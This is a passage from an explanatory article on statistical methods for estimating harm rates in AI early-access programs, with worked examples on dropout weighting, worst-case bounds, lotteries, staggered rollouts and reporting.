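| Stayed and harmed | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| Weight for each person who stayed | 2 | 1.11 | |
| Weighted number harmed | 100 | 40 | 140 |

The true rate of harm is 14%, but the survey finds 86 people harmed out of 820, or 10.5%. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by weighting each person who stayed by 1 divided by their chance of staying. A complainer who stayed counts as two people (1/0.5), and anyone else who stayed counts as 1.11 (1/0.9). The weighted total is 140 harmed out of 1,000, or 14%.

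Over a longer period, the developer can update the weights with what it learns about each person. If a complainer has a 50% chance of staying through the second week and then an 80% chance of staying through the third, their weight becomes 1/(0.5 × 0.8), or 2.5.

The correction assumes that complainers who left were harmed as often as complainers who stayed, and that the same is true of people who didn't complain. Suppose instead that 70 of the 100 harmed complainers left, but only 30 of the 100 unharmed ones did. Half of the complainers still stay, so the weights are the same. Now 66 of the 820 people surveyed were harmed, or 8.0%, and weighting raises this only to 10%. The true rate is still 14%, and the developer can't detect the error from its own data, because it never learns how many of the people who left were harmed.

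Mansournia and Altman distinguish between known and estimated weights. When researchers set the chances of selection, as in a survey that samples more older people, they know the weights and can use them to remove the bias. If people decide whether to answer, researchers have to estimate the weights from a model, and nobody can guarantee that the model includes everything that predicts both dropout and the outcome, as it must.

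Very large weights can also make the estimate unreliable. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* lists extreme weights as a source of biased results. If only two of the 200 complainers had stayed, each would count as 100 people. The estimate would be 4% if neither had been harmed, 14% if one had and 24% if both had.

This could easily happen in a long study that depends on active users. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) describes a pilot of a mental health chatbot with about 300 participants. In the first two weeks, 99% used it, but only 35% used it at all in the second half of the year. The average weight by then would be almost three, and much higher for the kinds of people most likely to stop.

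### Worst-case bounds

The developer can also bound the harm rate without assuming anything about the 180 people who left. If none of them was harmed, the rate is 86 out of 1,000, or 8.6%. If all of them were, it is 266 out of 1,000, or 26.6%. The true rate must lie between these bounds. The same method works in the version where weighting failed, where the bounds are 6.6% and 24.6%.

The bounds are 18 percentage points apart, the same as the share of people who left. A larger study with the same dropout rate would have bounds just as far apart. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried this approach for surveys in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. Manski applied it to questions of cause and effect in 1990.

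Wide bounds are still useful if both ends lead to the same decision. If a developer had agreed to delay its launch when more than 30% of users were harmed, it could go ahead. If the limit were 10%, it would need to know more about the people who left.

The best way to find out how many of the people who left were harmed is to contact a random sample of them and try hard to get answers. In the original example, 54 of the 180 people who left were harmed. If the developer reached 60 of the 180, chosen at random, it would expect to find about 18 harmed. Scaling up to all 180 gives 54, and adding the 86 harmed people already known gives 140, a harm rate of 14%. Sampling only 60 would give a margin of error of roughly 1.7 percentage points either way.

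The follow-up helps even if some people don't respond. If 15 of the 60 never answered, they would represent 45 of the 180, and the worst-case bounds would be 4.5 points apart instead of 18. Calling 60 people and paying them for their time would cost very little compared with training a model.

### Dropout in real chatbot trials

Several recent chatbot studies report how many participants they lost, so we can see how much the losses could matter. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) randomly assigned some people to talk to a chatbot every day for a week and others only to report how lonely they felt. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for 21 days. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot and measured distress a week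 later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion-chatbot service, twice about a year apart, with no comparison group.

The last column gives the distance between the worst-case bounds for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone became lonelier. In a trial with two groups, this distance is the sum of the two dropout rates, because the missing people in each group could all have done well or all have done badly.

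| Study | Started | Finished | Lost, chatbot group | Lost, comparison group | Distance between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 826 | 676 | 23% | 14% | 36 points |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 155 | 13% | 17% | 31 points |
| *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* | 254 | 171 | 35% | 31% | 66 points |
| *Living with AI Companions* | 1,182 | 439 | 63% | | 63 points |

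None of these studies could support a firm conclusion about a harm recorded as yes or no without some assumption about the people who left. The same is true of most studies with high dropout. These studies are still worth considering, but their conclusions depend heavily on such assumptions.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the daily task took about 20 minutes in the chatbot group and less than two in the comparison group, so tedium probably explains much of the difference in dropout. The paper correctly notes that this difference doesn't affect its comparison of loneliness before and after a chat within the chatbot group. But if people who got nothing from the chatbot quit, the remaining chats would still look more helpful than chatting was for the whole group.

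Similar dropout in both groups, as in the breakup trial (p = 0.60), is only mildly reassuring. If 30 of every 100 chatbot users leave because the chatbot upset them, and 30 of every 100 people in the other group leave out of boredom, the dropout rates are equal but the people who remain in the two groups are no longer comparable. The trial's main statistical model kept all 254 participants, but 83 of them contributed only their answers from before the follow-up. The model in effect fills in their later answers from the pattern among similar people, which relies on much the same assumption as weighting.

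Guingrich and Graziano analyzed only people who finished the study, as planned in advance, and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. They also report which groups people dropped out of and when. Of those who dropped out, 89% left before the second-week survey. The study also had a removal rule, under which people who did their daily task on fewer than four days in a week could become ineligible to continue.

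*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that participants in a four-week trial of ChatGPT were on average less lonely at the end, though heavy use was associated with worse outcomes. This trial had stricter rules. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), it counted only participants who completed every weekly survey, never missed more than three daily surveys in a row, and had at least 10 conversations. The results could therefore exclude someone who found the chatbot upsetting and avoided it for most of a week.

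The rules make sense for studying what a month of regular use does to people who keep it up, but a developer can't use the resulting data to learn what will happen to everyone who starts. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* describes analyses limited to people who followed the plan as a known source of bias.

The Character.AI survey kept people in its analysis after they stopped using chatbots, which more studies should do. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped, and the researchers recorded their use as zero. The results were consistent when the researchers repeated the analysis without those 108 people. To allow for the 743 people who didn't answer, they used a Heckman correction, which models who responds together with the outcome. Unlike simple weighting, it can account for people dropping out for unmeasured reasons related to the outcome,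 but it assumes a particular mathematical form for that relationship.

When one group loses more people than the other, researchers can narrow the bounds by trimming. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had more missing results in the treated group. On one task, the researchers dropped 23.7% of the control group's results, first from one end of the range and then from the other, to see how far the estimate could move. The estimated effect of −4.96 became −7.01 or −3.34, so it stayed negative. On another task they had to trim 29.3%, and the estimate of +0.77 widened to a range of −1.58 to +1.90, which includes zero. Trimming assumes that the treatment never made anyone more likely to hand in their work, which the researchers consider doubtful for the second task.

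### Reweighting a gated program

The same weights can correct for admission. In the gated version of the invented program, screening rejected 90 of the 100 misusers, and the rate fell to 1.10 per 1,000 sessions.

One in ten misusers got in, so each misuser who got in should count as 10 people. All 9,900 ordinary users got in, so each counts as one.

| | Admitted | Violations | Weight | Weighted violations | Weighted sessions |
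|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 9,900 | 990 | 1 | 990 | 990,000 |
| Misusers | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone | 9,910 | 1,090 | | 1,990 | 1,000,000 |

The weighted rate is 1.99 per 1,000, exactly what open access would produce. But this match depends on the developer knowing that all 90 rejected applicants were misusers. A real admission process also rejects applicants who would not have misused the system, and nobody can observe what rejected applicants would have done.

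The calculation also assumes that the 90 rejected misusers would have behaved like the 10 who got in, but those who passed screening may be more careful or less committed to misuse. If the 90 had committed 50 violations per 1,000 sessions instead of 100, the rate under open access would be 1.54, compared with 2.89 if they had committed 200.

Even when the assumption holds, the weighted rate depends heavily on chance, because half of the weighted violations come from just 10 people, although the program has almost a million sessions. Suppose that 30% of misusers commit all of the misusers' violations, about 33 each in a month, and the rest sign up but commit none. On average, a group of 10 misusers would include three heavy misusers. With only one, the weighted rate would be 1.32, and with five it would be 2.66. Chance alone would produce an error at least that large about 30% of the time.

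If the gate had stopped all 100 misusers, there would be no admitted misusers to weight, and no adjustment could raise the rate above 1.00 per 1,000. This is a failure of positivity, as when a replay lacks requests that nobody has made yet. Worst-case bounds would still work, but with only 1% of applicants missing they would span an elevenfold range, from 0.99 per 1,000 if the 100 misusers committed no violations to 10.99 if every one of their sessions were a violation.

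The developer can prevent some of this bias when it designs the admission rule. Suppose it sorts applicants into 9,000 who look safe and 1,000 it isn't sure about. It could admit 200 of the 1,000 at random and watch them closely, instead of rejecting them all. Each of the 1,000 would have a 1 in 5 chance of admission, so each person admitted from that group would get a weight of 5 in the analysis. Because the developer set that chance itself, the weight doesn't depend on a model of who got in. No developer should do this with applicants it believes are planning an attack. For them it needs other evidence, such as red-teaming or replayed conversations from before it introduced the rule.

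### What no incidents can rule out

Some programs will record no serious incidents. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". With no serious incidents in 3,000 sessions, a developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 1,000.

If a model will have 10 million sessions a day, an incident rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 incidents a day. To rule out a rate above 1 in a million, the developer would need about 3 million sessions without an incident.

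The rule holds only if the sessions are independent. Suppose that 1% of users are misusers, and that only they cause a certain kind of incident, in a tenth of their sessions. The overall rate is then 1 in 1,000. If each of the 3,000 sessions comes from a different person chosen at random, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents, as the rule predicts. But if the developer takes 100 sessions from each of 30 people chosen at random, that chance rises to about 74%, because the sample will often include no misusers, even though the overall rate is the same.

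Software companies have had this problem with ordinary product tests. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) found that treating every observation as independent caused too many false alarms in a test at Uber, because the same user produces many observations. They corrected for this by grouping the data by user.

A cautious developer should apply the rule of three to people as well as sessions. If it finds no misusers among 30 people, the true share of misusers could still be as high as about 10%. Both limits apply only to the kind of people the developer sampled.

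### A lottery for places on the waitlist

The designs so far estimate how often harm occurs. A developer may also want to know whether the system caused the harm, since some users would have become distressed or lost money anyway. If the program has more applicants than places, the developer can find out by admitting applicants at random and comparing them with those who weren't admitted.

Suppose 2,000 people apply for 1,000 places. The developer assigns the places by lottery and surveys all 2,000 applicants three months later, including winners who never logged in, quit or were banned. Sixty winners and 40 losers report a serious episode of distress. In an intention-to-treat analysis, the offer of access raised the risk by 2 percentage points, from 4% to 6%.

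That figure is diluted if some winners never use the system. If 80% of winners used it and no losers did, the effect among those who used it because they won is 2/0.8, or 2.5 points. If 10% of losers got in through a friend's account, it is 2/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 2.9. Both corrections assume that winning has no effect on people who would use the system either way or wouldn't use it at all. *Allowing for missing outcome data and incomplete uptake of randomised interventions* covers this problem for an online alcohol program. It notes that the standard correction uses only people with complete data, so it needs weighting or a similar method when dropout is related to variables the researchers have measured.

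Applicants who lose the lottery have no usage logs, so researchers can compare them with winners only on outcomes measured outside the product. These include distress, debt, sleep, exam results and doctor visits, tracked through surveys or records that people agree to share. The comparison can't be used to study violations of the system's rules, because people without an account can't commit them.

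Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, used this design to test Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges either to get the app or to wait, and surveyed both groups every two weeks for six weeks. Students with the app reported more positive feelings and less loneliness. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and holds shares in it.

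Cachia and colleagues included students however much they used the app, even those who tried it once and gave up. This didn't help with students who stopped answering the surveys. Judging from the final survey's statistics, only about 350 of the 486 completed it. People on a waitlist also know they are waiting, and people with a new app may feel they ought to report some benefit. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the app's content from the general effect of taking part. In a study of harm, this might make the results understate the harm.

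A lottery among applicants shows the effect on people like the applicants. If a developer has already rejected anyone who seemed vulnerable, a lottery among the rest won't show how the system affects vulnerable people.

### Random order in a staggered rollout

A developer that plans to admit everyone eventually can randomize when they get in. If Tesla had chosen the same number of drivers at random for each wave, instead of starting with the highest Safety Scores, later waves would not have brought in less careful drivers than earlier ones.

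Suppose the invented program admits its 10,000 applicants in four randomly assigned waves of 2,500, one each month, and bans half of each wave's remaining misusers at the end of each month. In the third month, the average violation rates would be as follows.

| Wave | Time in the program | Violations per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third month | 1.25 |
| 2 | Second month | 1.50 |
| 3 | First month | 1.99 |
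| 4 | Still waiting | |

All three waves started with the same mix of people and use the same version of the system in the same month, so the differences between them must come from what happened after each wave joined, which here is the bans. The newest wave gives the best estimate for people joining without a gate. Its data begin at first access, as in the new-user design in drug research.

The fourth wave works as a waitlist group for outcomes such as distress, but only until it gets access in the fourth month. After that, no comparison group remains. This design can't detect the effect of a year's use unless the developer makes some people wait a year, and those people may not accept the wait, especially if a competitor offers immediate access.

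Companies already randomize rollouts of updates to existing products. In Uber's system, a new feature first goes to 1% of users, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. At each stage before the last, an equally large random group keeps the old version. Software monitors measures such as crashes and failed logins, and can reverse the update if they get worse.

AI developers could do the same with a new model. Both groups have accounts, so the developer can compare violations in the logs, which isn't possible in a waitlist lottery. The developer should count people in the group they started in, even if they quit or get banned, and survey them as well.

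Zhao and colleagues warn that an experiment in a couple of cities may not predict what happens when everyone gets the feature. An experiment on trusted partners may not either. A very small first stage can also miss misuse, because a random 100 of the 10,000 applicants would include no misusers more than a third of the time. And a random sample of the public will eventually include someone dangerous. The design suits an update that adds a little risk to a public product, but probably not a model that the developer is holding back because it can break into computer networks.

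### Harm to people who don't use the system

Lotteries and staggered rollouts rely on the assumption that one person's access doesn't affect anyone in the comparison group. Misuse often violates this assumption because it usually harms people other than the user.

A town of 100,000 might hold a lottery for access to the system, with 1,000 winners and 1,000 losers. Some of the winners use the system to write convincing scam messages, and 50 people in the town lose money as a result. If the victims are a random cross-section of the town, each group would include about half a victim on average. The trial would show no difference between the groups, although the system had caused 50 frauds.

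The effect can also make a system look worse than it is. If winners tell friends on the waitlist what they learned from a health chatbot, those friends benefit too, and the measured benefit shrinks.

A developer can account for local effects by randomizing whole towns, schools or companies and surveying everyone in them, whether or not they use the system. This takes many more people, because 40 schools provide little more than 40 independent observations, however many students they have. It also doesn't work for harms such as cyberattacks, which can hit a hospital on another continent and so leave no group safely out of reach. For those harms, the developer has to rely on reports from victims, security firms and police, which usually don't show what would have happened without the system.

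### What a program should publish

Most early-access programs won't run a lottery, but any of them could publish better counts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) is a good model. It tested whether people are less easily persuaded by a chatbot once they know it is trying to persuade them. It reports the dropout rate for each group (6.3%, 8.2% and 8.1%), the last page that each of 228 people submitted before they stopped, and that five people left while the disclosure was on their screen. These counts let a reader check whether the disclosure itself drove people away.

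An AI developer that cites early access as evidence of safety should publish:

- the exact rate it set out to estimate, including who it covers, over what period, and how it treats people who quit or lose their accounts
- the number of people who applied, were rejected, got access, used the system, quit and were banned, with reasons and dates
- violations and reported harms for each of these groups, counted from first access, including anything known from after they left
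- the number of people behind each rate, as well as the number of sessions, and an upper limit wherever the count is zero
- separate rates for each wave of users and each version of the system
- the response rate for every survey, with the result before and after weighting and the worst-case bounds
- the kinds of people who had no chance of getting in, and whether they will have access after general release.
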